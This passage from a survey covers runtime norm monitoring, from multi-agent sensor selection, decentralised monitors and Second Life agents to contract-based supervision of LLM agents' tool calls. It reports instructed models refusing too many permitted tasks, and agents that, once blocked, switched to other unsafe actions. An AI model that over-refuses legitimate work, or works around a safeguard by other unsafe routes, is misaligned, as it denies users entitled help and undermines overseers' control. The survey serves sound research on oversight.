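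- An "optimal" monitor tries every affordable set and keeps the one that detects the most, which is feasible only in the small scenarios.

The next table gives the average share of norms that the chosen sensors could monitor in the large scenarios. "Partly" means the monitor may have to infer from observed actions whether a norm is in force.

| Budget as a share of the cost of all sensors | Criado's selection | Cheapest first |
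|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% fully, 14% partly | 26% fully, 13% partly |
| 40% | 52% fully, 19% partly | 50% fully, 16% partly |
| 60% | 67% fully, 18% partly | 67% fully, 15% partly |
| 80% | 79% fully, 15% partly | 78% fully, 13% partly |

When the budget varied, Criado's monitor detected on average 7–16% more violations and fulfilments than the cheapest-first monitor. It detected 1–4% fewer than the dynamic monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant, and took 71–94% less time. In the small scenarios, it found 89% of what the optimal monitor found.

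She also used four sets of planning problems from an existing benchmark, including logistics and intrusion detection, in which an agent pursued a goal instead of acting at random. Here her monitor detected 17–114% more than the dynamic one, and 7–12% more than the cheapest-first one. The dynamic monitor did badly partly because it kept switching sensors. It could rarely rule out that someone had performed an action while the relevant sensor was off, so it could not establish that an agent had neglected a duty.

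Choosing sensors carefully has a consistent but modest advantage over buying the cheapest ones. The advantage may be different in a real building or marketplace, because even the benchmark problems had randomly generated norms and sensors. Real norms often concern the same few actions, such as payments and deliveries, which could make a careful choice more valuable.

Criado also discusses a method by Stoller and colleagues that estimates the probability of a violation from the events likely to have occurred during a gap in the trace. It can give an answer where her monitor would report "unknown", but it needs training data, and its verdict may change if someone later recovers the missing events. It is therefore better suited to deciding what to investigate than to imposing penalties.

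### Dividing the work between monitors

Even if sensors cover every event, sending all the data to one monitor can create a bottleneck. In *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017) address this problem for protocols, which specify the messages agents may exchange and their order. They want to give each group of agents its own monitor and still detect every violation a central monitor would.

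They write protocols as *trace expressions*, each of which describes a set of event sequences. The expression ε stands for the empty sequence, and *a* : τ stands for event *a* followed by a sequence from τ. Other operators join two expressions one after the other (·), allow either one (∨), require both at once (∧), or interleave their events freely (shuffle). An expression can also contain itself. For example,

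τ = *o* : *p* : (τ ∨ ε)

describes a customer who orders and pays, one or more times. After each event, the monitor rewrites the expression into what may follow, much as progression does with a formula. If the expression does not allow the event, the monitor reports a violation.

Trace expressions can describe more than LTL3 formulas can. For example, τ = ε ∨ (*o* : (τ · (*p* : ε))) describes traces with any number of orders followed by the same number of payments. LTL cannot express this with plain propositions because it cannot count without limit.

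Splitting a protocol between monitors can lose information. In one of the paper's examples, the students Alice and Carol are running experiments. If the results are good, Alice asks their supervisor Dave for a meeting. Otherwise Carol asks their colleague Bob for one. The protocol allows only one of the two messages. Suppose each person has a separate monitor that checks only that person's part of the protocol. If Alice and Carol both send their messages, every monitor observes permitted behaviour and none detects the violation.

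Ferrando and colleagues call such a pair of events a *critical point*. The protocol either makes the two events mutually exclusive or requires one to come before the other, but no agent takes part in both. To check the pair, one monitor must cover at least one agent from each event. The DecAMon algorithm finds suitable groupings as follows:

1. It searches the trace expression for critical points.
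2. For each critical point, it selects one agent from each event and puts them in the same group.
3. It merges groups that have an agent in common.
4. It repeats this for every possible selection and returns all the resulting groupings.

In the example, Alice or Dave must share a monitor with Carol or Bob, which gives four possible groupings. The other two people can have separate monitors. The paper proves that, with any grouping DecAMon returns, one of the monitors detects a violation of a critical point exactly when a central monitor would.

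Ferrando and colleagues tested DecAMon on 11 protocols using a 2015 laptop. It took about 0.3 seconds or less for ten of them. The other protocol, which had 15 agents and 5,632 groupings of those agents, took 122 seconds. A version of DecAMon that stops at the first grouping took 9 milliseconds. For three protocols, every agent could have its own monitor. In the 15-agent protocol, even the groupings with the most separate monitors put six agents under one monitor. The tests did not measure how much work or network traffic the separate monitors would save.

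Communication delays limit how far a monitor can be split. If sending and receiving a message are separate events, each involves only one agent, so checking that a received message was sent requires one monitor for both agents. When one agent sends messages to two others, all three need the same monitor. A designer can relax this requirement by assuming that the network delivers only messages that someone has sent.

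### Monitors that exchange information

DecAMon's monitors do not communicate with each other. Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, describes two methods for monitoring properties in linear temporal logic in which the monitors do communicate. His main application is a road network for autonomous vehicles, where each monitor observes one location.

In the first method, by Bauer and Falcone, monitors send each other formulas. Suppose a bank's monitor can observe only payments (*p*) and a courier's monitor only deliveries (*g*). Both start with *p* ∧ F *g*, meaning that the customer pays now and the merchant delivers now or later. If a monitor cannot observe a proposition, progression replaces it with a formula about whether it held in the previous state.

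| | Bank's monitor | Courier's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| After state 1, with a payment | Y *g* ∨ F *g* | Y *p* ∧ F *g* |
| After exchanging formulas | Y *p* ∧ F *g* | Y *g* ∨ F *g* |
| After state 2, with a delivery | Y *g* ∨ F *g* | true |

In state 1, the bank's monitor confirms the payment but cannot determine whether there was a delivery, so it adds Y *g*. The courier's monitor cannot observe the payment and adds Y *p*. Each then sends its formula to the other, which can check whether the unobserved event occurred. Each monitor sends at most one message per state, but every monitor must be able to reach every other.

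In Testerink's own method, monitors send observations instead. In each state, a monitor passes its neighbours its new observations and any it received in the previous state. Information from a monitor three connections away therefore arrives three states late. The receiving monitor gives a verdict only if every trace that fits the information it has so far leads to the same one. With *k* monitors, the verdict comes at most *k* states later than it would from a monitor that observes everything directly, provided that every relevant observation eventually arrives. The monitors do not all need to be directly connected, so the method suits a road where each one communicates only with the next.

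Testerink acknowledges that the delay can be a problem for some norm-based programming languages, which assume that a sanction follows a violation immediately. He decentralises monitoring partly because an organisation may be forbidden to collect sensitive data in one place, but if monitors pass on everything they receive, one of them can end up with all of it. Exchanging formulas discloses less, though a formula can still reveal whether a customer has paid.

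Both methods assume that the monitors cooperate. If the agents themselves have to do the monitoring, they need a reason to spend effort on it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) proposes paying them in scrip, a currency that is valid only within the system. Fees for using the system's services fund the payments. Fines would be an unreliable source, because an offender could leave and return under another identity. In some cases the scheme leads to an equilibrium with no violations, and in others it makes the probability of a violation as small as the designer wants. In simulations with as few as 1,000 agents, the distribution of scrip quickly settled into the one that the theory requires.

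### Blocking an action before a breach becomes unavoidable

A platform that regiments a norm, for example by refusing a language-model agent's tool call, must decide whether to allow an action before it happens. Checking only whether the action breaks the norm may not be enough, because a compliant action can make a later breach unavoidable.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study this decision using *guards*. A guard is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the platform permits. It should prevent every violation, leave every compliant course of action open, and avoid deadlock, where it permits no next state.

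Unlike the monitors described so far, a guard uses a model of everything that can happen in the system. Suppose a merchant's account must never be overdrawn. The merchant can decline a contract, after which nothing changes, or sign it. If the merchant signs, the goods arrive in the next state and the bill overdraws the account in the one after. An anticipatory monitor reports nothing until the overdraft, because the rule "never overdrawn" does not mention contracts. A guard can use the model to block the signature.

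The guard has to look far enough ahead to do this. The paper has an example with the same structure, where a window of three states is enough and a window of two is not:

| Window | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Three states | the overdraft is within the window, so the guard blocks the signature | does not arise |
| Two states | the overdraft is outside the window, so the guard permits the signature | every continuation leads to the overdraft, so the guard blocks them all |

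With the shorter window, the merchant ends up with a contract that the platform will not let it perform. The guard still prevents the overdraft, but the result is a deadlock.

The window a guard needs depends on the system as well as the norm. For a rule that something must always hold, a window as long as the number of states in the model is enough, because any longer run must repeat a state. Some norms, even very short ones, need a window as long as the longest path without a repeated state. The time needed to search all possible continuations within the window grows exponentially with the window's length.

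For many safety norms, the designer can avoid this search. An algorithm in the paper lists in advance every state from which all paths lead to a violation, in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. At runtime, the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. In the example, the list includes the state in which the merchant has just signed. This gives perfect enforcement with a lookahead of one step, but the designer has to analyse the whole model first, and again whenever the system changes.

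Obligations without a deadline are harder to enforce. Suppose a merchant must deliver eventually. If the guard always permits another day of waiting, the merchant can wait forever. If it forbids waiting past a certain day, it rules out later deliveries that would also have complied. No guard can enforce such a norm perfectly, but one with a long enough window can enforce it by adding a deadline.

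Even this works only because waiting is a move in the model that the guard can disable. A real platform cannot force a merchant to act or block events outside its control, such as a bill falling due. The results therefore apply best to norms that agents can break only through actions the platform must approve.

Alechina and colleagues also assume that the guard has a complete and accurate record of the past. In the example of the ambiguous bank transfer, an imperfect monitor can return "undefined", but a guard for the merchant's rule must either permit or block the customer's next order. Permitting it might allow a breach, and blocking it might turn away a customer who has paid.

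## Monitors connected to virtual worlds and agent platforms

Path checkers, automata and guards all take as input a sequence of states in which every proposition is already true or false. A virtual world instead produces coordinates and animations, and an agent platform produces messages. To monitor either one, a developer must first write software that turns this data into propositions.

### From raw events to propositions

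Suppose an agent in a virtual football game needs the proposition "Su Monday has passed the ball to Ras Ruby". The game's server instead sends the positions and velocities of the players and the ball, and reports when a player's animation changes, for example from running to kicking. So the developer has to define how close to the ball a player must be to count as having it, and which sequence of positions and animations counts as a pass.

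The developer also has to decide when a new state begins. Data about different players arrives at different times, so one state may combine one player's new position with another's older one. Some events extend over several states. For example, a kick can be identified as a pass only when a team-mate receives the ball.

*Improving Awareness of Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Ranathunga, 2013) describes an "information representation gap" between the data from virtual worlds and the abstract terms in which agents reason. If the software translates the data into those terms incorrectly, for example by recording a pass that never happened, the monitor's verdicts can also be wrong.

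### Sitting and standing in Second Life

Second Life is an online world where people move and talk through animated figures called avatars. Cranefield and Li wanted to help groups of users monitor their own rules within a limited area, for example during a lecture or a meeting. They wrote a script that runs inside Second Life and regularly checks for avatars up to 96 metres away. It reads each avatar's name and current animation, such as sitting, standing or flying.

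Two lists control the translation into propositions. One assigns avatars to groups, such as "leader" and "follower". The other, a filter, specifies which animations to record for which avatars or groups. For example, the proposition *follower_sitting* is true if at least one follower is sitting. The script sends a new state only when the recorded propositions change.

The script sends the rule and then each new state as private Twitter messages, which Cranefield and Li chose to avoid local firewall restrictions. A Java program outside Second Life collects the messages, adds each new state to the history and restarts the model checker on the whole history. If the checker finds a violation, the program notifies the script, which can show the result to its user without other avatars noticing. At the time, Twitter allowed 140 characters per message and 70 requests an hour. This was enough for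 testing, but Cranefield and Li suggested a different message service for regular use.

Their simplest rule is that nobody may fly, which might suit a group that re-enacts history:

true ▷ ¬*any_flying*

The group "any" contains all avatars, so a violation shows that somebody flew but not who. To penalise the offender, an institution would have to record a separate proposition for each avatar.

Their other rule says that once the leader stands, no follower may sit from the next state on until the leader sits again:

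*leader_standing* ▷ X(¬*follower_sitting* U *leader_sitting*)

They tested it on four states:

| State | Recorded | Expectation from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | the leader sits | none |
| s2 | the leader stands | X(¬*follower_sitting* U *leader_sitting*): open |
| s3 | a follower sits | ¬*follower_sitting* U *leader_sitting*: violated |
| s4 | the leader sits | none |

The checker reported a violation in s3 of an expectation that had arisen in s2, which is correct.

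In this test, the follower sits down after the leader has stood up. The checker could miss a follower who was already sitting and never gets up. If the script records only the three propositions in the rule, none of them changes after the leader stands, so the script sends no new state until the leader sits down again. At that point *leader_sitting* is true, and the checker reports that the expectation is fulfilled.

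Cranefield and Li describe the opposite mistake. If two followers are getting up and the script polls when only one is standing, the slower follower counts as violating the rule, because "next" allows no time to react. They suggest using a real-time logic or having the script produce regular clock ticks. If each tick started a new state, the designer could allow followers a few ticks to stand up, and the monitor could also detect the follower who never gets up.

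The scripting language restricts what the monitor can observe. A script can detect when someone gives money or items to the object it is attached to, but not when these pass between other avatars. It can detect public chat, but the designer has to define a pattern for each kind of message that should become a proposition. Cranefield and Li propose special objects that participants must use for important actions. In a meeting, for example, they could touch an object on the table to request a turn to speak. The monitor can then detect these actions, but only if everyone follows the convention.

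The two rules worked as intended, but Cranefield and Li did not test more complex scenarios or measure how the system scales. They mention that companies already sold sensors that monitored large areas of Second Life. This suggests that data collection could scale, but it doesn't show whether a checker that restarts with every new state could.

### Expectations in Jason

Ranathunga and colleagues sent the verdict to a software agent that can act on it, whereas in the 2009 system a person reads it. Their agents run on Jason, an interpreter for programs based on beliefs, desires and intentions. A Jason program consists mainly of plans, each of which starts in response to a particular event, such as the agent acquiring a new belief or goal.

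Ranathunga and colleagues added two built-in actions to Jason. The action `start_monitoring` hands an expectation to a monitor, and `stop_monitoring` ends the monitoring. When the monitor reaches a verdict, the agent receives a belief, `fulf` or `viol`, with the name of the expectation and the number of the state where this occurred. The agent also receives details of which rule was involved and when it fired. Programmers can write plans that respond to these beliefs as they would to any others.

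The state number prevents Jason from losing repeated events. Jason does not generate a new belief if the agent already has one with the same content. Without the number, an agent that observed two robberies in consecutive states would register only one.

A special agent could instead monitor the others and send them messages. Ranathunga and colleagues consider this suitable for official norms, but think it creates too much communication when each agent wants to monitor its own expectations. Their design also lets developers connect a different monitor without changing the agents' plans, though they must write a Java class for each new monitor.

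The 2011 version could report when an expectation was fulfilled or violated, but not when it became active. To be notified of both fulfilment and violation, an agent needed two copies of the monitor for the same expectation.

### The "give and go" pass

Ranathunga and colleagues demonstrated the extension with a football tactic called "give and go". One player passes the ball to a team-mate and runs forward, and the team-mate passes it back. In the demonstration, a person controls the avatar Su Monday, and a Jason agent controls Ras Ruby. Once Su Monday has passed the ball, the agent expects

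*a* U *b*

where *a* means that Su Monday is advancing towards the goal and *b* that she is in the penalty area. The agent passes the following values to `start_monitoring`:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of verdict | "fulf" in one call, "viol" in another |
| Name of the expectation | "move_to_target" |
| Monitor | "expectation_monitor" |
| Condition | "#once" |
| Expectation | *a* U *b* |
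| Other information | none |

The condition "#once" makes the rule fire exactly once, in the state where monitoring begins. The agent could not reliably name this state itself, because Jason carries out only one step of a plan in each reasoning cycle and the world may change before the monitor starts. The monitor therefore inserts the name of the current state just before monitoring begins.

While Su Monday keeps running, the expectation stays open. If she reaches the penalty area, the agent receives a `fulf` belief, and the corresponding plan tells Ras Ruby to kick the ball back. If she stops or turns around too early, the agent receives a `viol` belief, which starts this plan:

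```
+viol("move_to_target", X) <-
    !choose_and_enact_new_tactic.
```

Ras Ruby then runs towards the penalty area with the ball to try to score alone. In 2011, technical problems still prevented the avatar from making the kick that should follow a fulfilment.

The formula is stricter than the tactic because it requires Su Monday to be running in the first state. In a sample state the developers published, she is standing still when Ras Ruby receives the ball. If monitoring started in that state, *a* and *b* would both be false, and the agent would give up on the tactic immediately. A safer formula is ¬δ U (*a* U *b*), where δ marks the end of a short period in which she may start her run.

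### Getting better data out of Second Life

Football demands much more of the sensors than sitting and standing do. Ranathunga, Cranefield and Purvis (2011), in *Interfacing a Cognitive Agent Platform with Second Life*, explain that a script's sensor detects at most 16 avatars and objects per call, while a full match has 22 players and a ball. Short animations can also begin and end between two polls, and several scripts running at high frequency slow down the server.

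A program outside Second Life can instead log in as an avatar and receive an update whenever an animation or movement changes. It misses no short animations and does not burden the server. However, the server sends no updates while an object's movement stays the same, so the program has to estimate positions from the last known velocity. These estimates can be wrong for a fast-moving ball.

Ranathunga and colleagues combined the two methods. The outside program captures animations and messages and selects which objects to track. A script attached to the program's avatar sends the positions and velocities of those objects every 500 milliseconds. Whenever new data arrives, the framework produces a snapshot of all the relevant avatars and objects, using stored values and estimates to fill in what the new data doesn't include.

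The snapshot still consists mostly of numbers. Ranathunga and Cranefield (2012), in *Expectation and Complex Event Handling in BDI-based Intelligent Virtual Agents*, describe two further steps. The framework first works out relations within a single snapshot, such as which landmark a player is near. It then uses Esper, a program that searches streams of data for patterns, to detect complex events that extend over a series of snapshots.

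The detection of a goal from a high kick shows how one pattern builds on another:

1. In one snapshot, a player has the ball and starts the animation for a high kick. A player "has" the ball if nobody is closer to it and the distance is below a threshold.
2. The ball then rises above the ground and lands. The pattern requires four readings at ground level after one above it, because the ball can still appear on the ground for about two readings after the kick.
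3. The ball is in one of the goals after landing.

The developers chose the number four after testing. They also found that the patterns could not reliably distinguish a kicked goal from a dribbled one when a player kicked from very close to the goal or ran into it after kicking. Extra conditions removed most of the errors but not all. Such errors would produce wrong verdicts on a rule about who may score and how.

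Finally, the framework converts the detected events and relations into propositions and sends them to both Jason and the expectation monitor. The proposition for an event such as a pass becomes true in the state where the ball arrives, and it also records the state in which the ball was kicked.

Esper and the expectation monitor both look for patterns over time, but they have different strengths. Esper handles coordinates, distances and time limits, which the propositional monitor cannot process. However, Esper's patterns have no formal semantics, whereas the monitor's verdicts follow from definitions. All agents in a simulation share one set of Esper patterns, but each can start and stop monitoring its own expectations during the game.

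The developers also applied the framework to a virtual hospital in which medical students play junior doctors. One pattern detects whether a doctor has checked a patient's pulse, blood pressure, ECG and urine within 20 minutes. The students perform these checks by clicking on objects. Other avatars cannot observe the clicks, so the objects post a message in a chat channel for each one, which implements the remedy that Cranefield and Li had proposed.

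### Speed

On a computer with a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor, the framework took 45 milliseconds on average to produce a snapshot with two avatars, and not noticeably longer with up to six. Esper needed less than one millisecond for each item of data. In tests of ten minutes to an hour, with up to five moving avatars and five scripts, the developers found no clear relationship between the number of scripts and server load.

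The agents were slower than the sensors because one Jason reasoning cycle takes about 500 milliseconds, and several snapshots can arrive before an agent has dealt with the first. The framework reduces the load by discarding snapshots that repeat the previous one, and it can be configured to send data only when an interesting event occurs. The drawback of discarding snapshots is that, for the monitor, "next" means the next change, as in the 2009 system.

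The expectation monitor can take longer than a Jason cycle if the rule is complicated. An agent may therefore learn of a violation after a delay, and the state number in the belief shows how old the information is. The speed tests did not measure the monitor itself, so they are limited as evidence about its use in a large simulation. Six avatars are also far fewer than a football match needs.

### RV4JaCa in a hospital

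The translation is much easier when agents exchange structured messages. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor for JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with tools for programming the agents' environment and organisation. The main example is a system that helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. Staff talk to a chatbot, and Google's Dialogflow classifies what they want. Agents then check proposed assignments, search for better ones and query the hospital's database.

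RV4JaCa monitors the messages between agents in four steps:

1. A component called the Sniffer observes every message.
2. Another component converts the message into a standard data format, with fields for the sender, receiver, type and content, and sends it to a monitor outside JaCaMo.
3. The monitor checks whether the rules allow this message at this point.
4. If they do not, a special Monitor agent receives a new belief and can warn the agents involved.

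The rules are written in RML (Runtime Monitoring Language), which is based on trace expressions. A designer defines event types by listing the fields a message must contain, then specifies the order in which these events may occur. Other monitors that can process the same data format can replace the RML monitor.

One of the two published rules stops a user from changing the subject too early. If the user asks the assistant to check a bed assignment and receives a result, the user's next message must respond to it, such as by accepting the assignment, declining it or asking for a better one. If the assistant has no result to report, the user may change the subject.

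The other rule requires an agent to answer a question before anyone sends another message:

```
Main = {let ag1, ag2;
        question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*
```

Each question sets the values of the variables. If Alice asks Bob something, only an answer from Bob to Alice may follow. The star allows the sequence to repeat with different agents each time, so the designer does not have to change the rule when new agents join.

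However, this rule is too strict when conversations overlap. If Carol asks Dave a question before Bob has answered Alice, the monitor reports a violation, even though the two conversations are unrelated. The same happens if Bob has to ask a third agent before he can answer. A designer could allow both cases with the shuffle operator of trace expressions, which RML also has.

A longer 2023 article, also called *RV4JaCa*, includes a conversation log. A staff member asks for a bed for a patient, and the chatbot suggests bed 2233 and asks for confirmation. Instead of replying, the staff member asks whether bed 3134 would suit a different patient. The monitor reports a violation, and the chatbot says in Portuguese that it first needs a reply to its question.

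The log also shows that another agent had started to work on the new request before the violation report appeared. RV4JaCa thus detects a forbidden message but does not block it. This does little harm when the message only asks about a bed, but the report could come too late if the message triggered an irreversible action. The Monitor agent that comes with RV4JaCa also does nothing until a developer programs its reaction.

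The developers repeated earlier tests that involved real hospital data and bed-allocation staff, to see whether monitoring would noticeably delay the chatbot and whether warnings would arrive before its next reply. In the published log, the warning arrived in time. The developers did not run specific performance tests, so the case study shows that the components work together but not how many agents or messages they can handle.

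Some of the same researchers later turned to chatbots without a multi-agent system behind them. *RV4Rasa* (Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi, 2023) monitors whether a conversation between a user and a chatbot built with the Rasa framework follows a protocol. The experiments used a simulation where a chatbot helps a user design a factory floor. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) generalizes the approach, with implementations for Rasa and Dialogflow.

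### How the three systems compare

| | Second Life monitor | Jason in Second Life | RV4JaCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of events | a script that polls avatars' animations | positions, animations and messages, processed by Esper | messages between agents |
| Rule language | rules of expectation in temporal logic | rules of expectation in temporal logic | RML |
| Recipient of the verdict | the script's user | the agent that requested monitoring | a Monitor agent, which can warn others |
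| Evidence of scale | two rules, with at most four states each | speed tests of data processing with up to six avatars | a hospital case study without performance tests |

The rule languages differ less than the table suggests, since a developer could adapt each system's connection to use another monitor. The source of events matters more. RV4JaCa needs no equivalent of the football patterns because each message already identifies its sender, receiver and type. However, it inherits any mistakes Dialogflow makes in classifying a user's sentences. If Dialogflow mistakes an acceptance for a new question, the monitor will wrongly report that the user changed the subject.

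RV4JaCa's Sniffer can observe every message because all the agents run on the same platform. This may not be possible in an open marketplace. If each firm ran its agents on its own servers, the marketplace operator would see only the messages that passed through its own system. The Second Life monitors do not need access to other participants' software, but they have to infer from outward behaviour what RV4JaCa can read in a message.

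## Monitoring the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which the output of a large language model determines the next action. Some of this output is a *tool call*, which names a function, such as one that issues refunds, and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

Nobody can yet prove from a model's parameters that it will always obey a rule, so even its operator is in much the same position as an auction organiser who cannot see the bidders' code. However, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through its tool calls. These calls form a trace with one state per call, which a monitor can check like any other history. The agent's replies to its user can also do harm,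 but a monitor of tool calls does not cover them.

Like the messages in RV4JaCa, tool calls are already structured, and each specifies an action and its object. The operator's software runs the tools, so it can hold back a call until the monitor has checked it. This makes regimentation much easier than in an open marketplace.

### One rule and a five-call log

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give a typical rule for such agents: an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object. Suppose an agent tidies a company's files, and deletion is its only irreversible action. If *d* means that the agent deletes a file and *a* that the user approves a deletion, a simple version of the rule is

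*d* ▷ (true S *a*)

The constraint requires an approval now or earlier, so the monitor can settle it as soon as the agent proposes a deletion. A version with objects is

delete(*x*) ▷ (true S approve(*x*)), for every file *x*

The two versions give different results for the following log:

| Call | What happens | Rule without objects | Rule with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent lists the files | does not apply | does not apply |
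| 2 | the agent asks about the draft, and the user approves its deletion | does not apply | does not apply |
| 3 | the agent deletes the draft | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| 4 | the agent reads the budget | does not apply | does not apply |
| 5 | the agent deletes the budget | fulfilled | violated |

Without objects, the approval for the draft also covers the budget. The designer could require a new approval for each deletion, with *d* ▷ Y(¬*d* S *a*). This rule detects the violation in call 5, but it would also report a violation if the user approved two files in a row and the agent then deleted both. It would still let the agent delete the budget right after the approval for the draft.

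Agents create and receive new files as they work, so the designer cannot define a separate proposition for each file in advance. The rule therefore has to range over objects. In practice, the monitor keeps a list of approved files and looks up each file that the agent proposes to delete.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) reports a test in which an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send out a report on it. A monitor with a separate history for each incident blocked a report on incident B when only incident A had approval. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, the monitor let the report through. The approval also had to come from a trusted source, because a model's statement that it has approval is not evidence that it does.

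The rule with objects still lets an approval last forever. If someone restores the draft and rewrites it, the rule lets the agent delete it again under the old approval. Kekatos and colleagues use a logic in which a designer can set time limits. In their example, consent to an export must be at most 24 hours old, so an export complies 12 hours after the consent but violates the rule after 48 hours.

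### From a contract to an intervention

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses *contracts* with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's environment must do, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. In one of the paper's examples, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits each refund to $42:

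(¬*f* U *a*) ∧ G(*f* → *m*)

Here *f* means that the agent issues a refund, *a* that the approval takes place, and *m* that the amount is at most $42. ContrAgent handles a contract in four steps:

1. A designer writes the formulas in LTLf, or a language model drafts them from a policy document and a person reviews them.
2. The assumption and the guarantee each become a DFA, whose inputs are the truth values of the propositions.
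3. When the agent proposes a call, the software computes these truth values from the call and from stored counters, then advances both DFAs.
4. If the call would permanently violate the guarantee, ContrAgent blocks it, replaces it with a safer call or refers it to a person. It also tells the model which contract the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do first.

The next table extends the paper's example to four proposed calls:

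| Proposed call | Guarantee if the call ran | Response |
|---|---|---|
| refund of $30 | permanently violated, because there is no approval | block |
| approval | currently satisfied | allow |
| refund of $50 | permanently violated, because the amount is too high | block |
| refund of $40 | currently satisfied | allow |

ContrAgent removes each blocked call from the monitored trace, because the attempted $30 refund would otherwise leave the guarantee permanently violated. Ferrando recommends keeping rejected attempts in a separate record, since an auditor may want to know what the agent tried to do.

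ContrAgent progresses each formula instead of building the complete DFAs in advance. It reports a permanent violation only when the formula simplifies to "false". It lacks the satisfiability test that Winkler and colleagues add, so it can be late to detect an unavoidable breach.

Before the agent starts, ContrAgent also checks whether the contracts can all be satisfied together. This check finds duties that always conflict, such as disclosing a buyer's name and keeping it secret. It would miss the conflict in Maggi and colleagues' investment example, because those rules conflict only after the investor has made certain choices.

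Some duties, such as eventually confirming every refund, have no deadline. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open duties, and a contract fails if the agent still does not act.

### How well the contracts worked

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

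| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Written instructions worked less well as the procedures became longer. With one or two conditions, the instructed model completed 87% of permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed only 18% because it refused too often. With ContrAgent, the model completed at least 77% at every length. With a weaker model, instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%, since its verdicts depend on the calls and not on how well the model understands the procedure. The weaker model did complete fewer permitted tasks.

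These results are strong, but the task suits the method because SOPBench procedures are already trees of conditions, which a program can turn into contracts almost directly. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from many models, the contracts detected only about 75%. Almost all the misses occurred because no contract covered the unsafe behaviour, so the 98% from the live test is not a general detection rate.

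In another test, the compliance score depended heavily on a single rule. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to comply with the policy, the figure fell to 0% in all three areas, mainly because of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%.

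### AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard

AgentSpec, the system that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe, has a simpler rule language. A rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. The file rule could look like this:

```
rule @check_deletion
trigger delete
check !approved_before
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If nobody has approved the deletion, AgentSpec prompts the user. It can also stop the agent, run another action or have the model reconsider. The rule is easy to read, but its temporal condition is in `approved_before`, a function that a programmer has to write. AgentSpec has no general definition of "before" that a designer could use in every rule.

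Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the temporal part into the language. In their system, Agent-C, the file rule is

```
Before(delete(file = f1), True,
       approve(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

In this rule, *f1* and *f2* can stand for any files. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to current data. For instance, a rule can let a customer-service agent open an order only if the agent has already identified the user and that user owns the order.

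Agent-C translates the rules and the history, including the proposed call, into first-order logic. An SMT solver then tests whether some continuation could satisfy all the rules together. Agent-C is therefore an anticipatory monitor and can detect conflicts between duties. It rejects the call unless the solver finds that such a continuation exists, so a formula that is too hard for the solver can block a harmless call but can't let a forbidden one through.

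Agent-C also intervenes earlier than the others, while the model is still producing the call. If the operator has access to the model's probabilities, Agent-C can discard only the call and let the model continue from the text before it. With commercial models that don't expose these probabilities, it has to request a new response, which takes more processing.

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
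|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | events, conditions in program code, responses | first-order rules about calls, results and stored data | LTLf contracts over propositions |
| Usual moment of intervention | before an action runs | while the model generates a call | before a call runs |
| Compliance | over 90% of unsafe code runs prevented; no hazardous actions in household tasks | 100% on τ-bench | 98% of forbidden SOPBench tasks blocked |
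| Task success | safe household tasks: from 58.6% to 54.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: from 71.8% to 75.2% | permitted SOPBench tasks: from 91% to 90% |
| Delay | about 1–3 ms to check the conditions | a solver query for each call, plus any regenerated text | about 0.1 ms per check |

The systems faced different tasks, so the table does not rank them. Kamath and colleagues compared some directly on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline tasks, using open-weight models. On average, agents complied with the policy 38% of the time without protection, 74% with a second model as judge, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C guarantees full compliance as long as the formal rules capture the policy, so its gain in task success is more informative. After rejecting a call, Agent-C can lead the model to a permitted one, such as identifying the customer first.

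Blocking does not always work so well. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review a τ-bench study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had switched to other unsafe actions. The different outcomes suggest that the rules must cover the whole task and that the agent needs a usable alternative after a rejection. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the nine main claims they examined, and each of these rests on only one or two studies.

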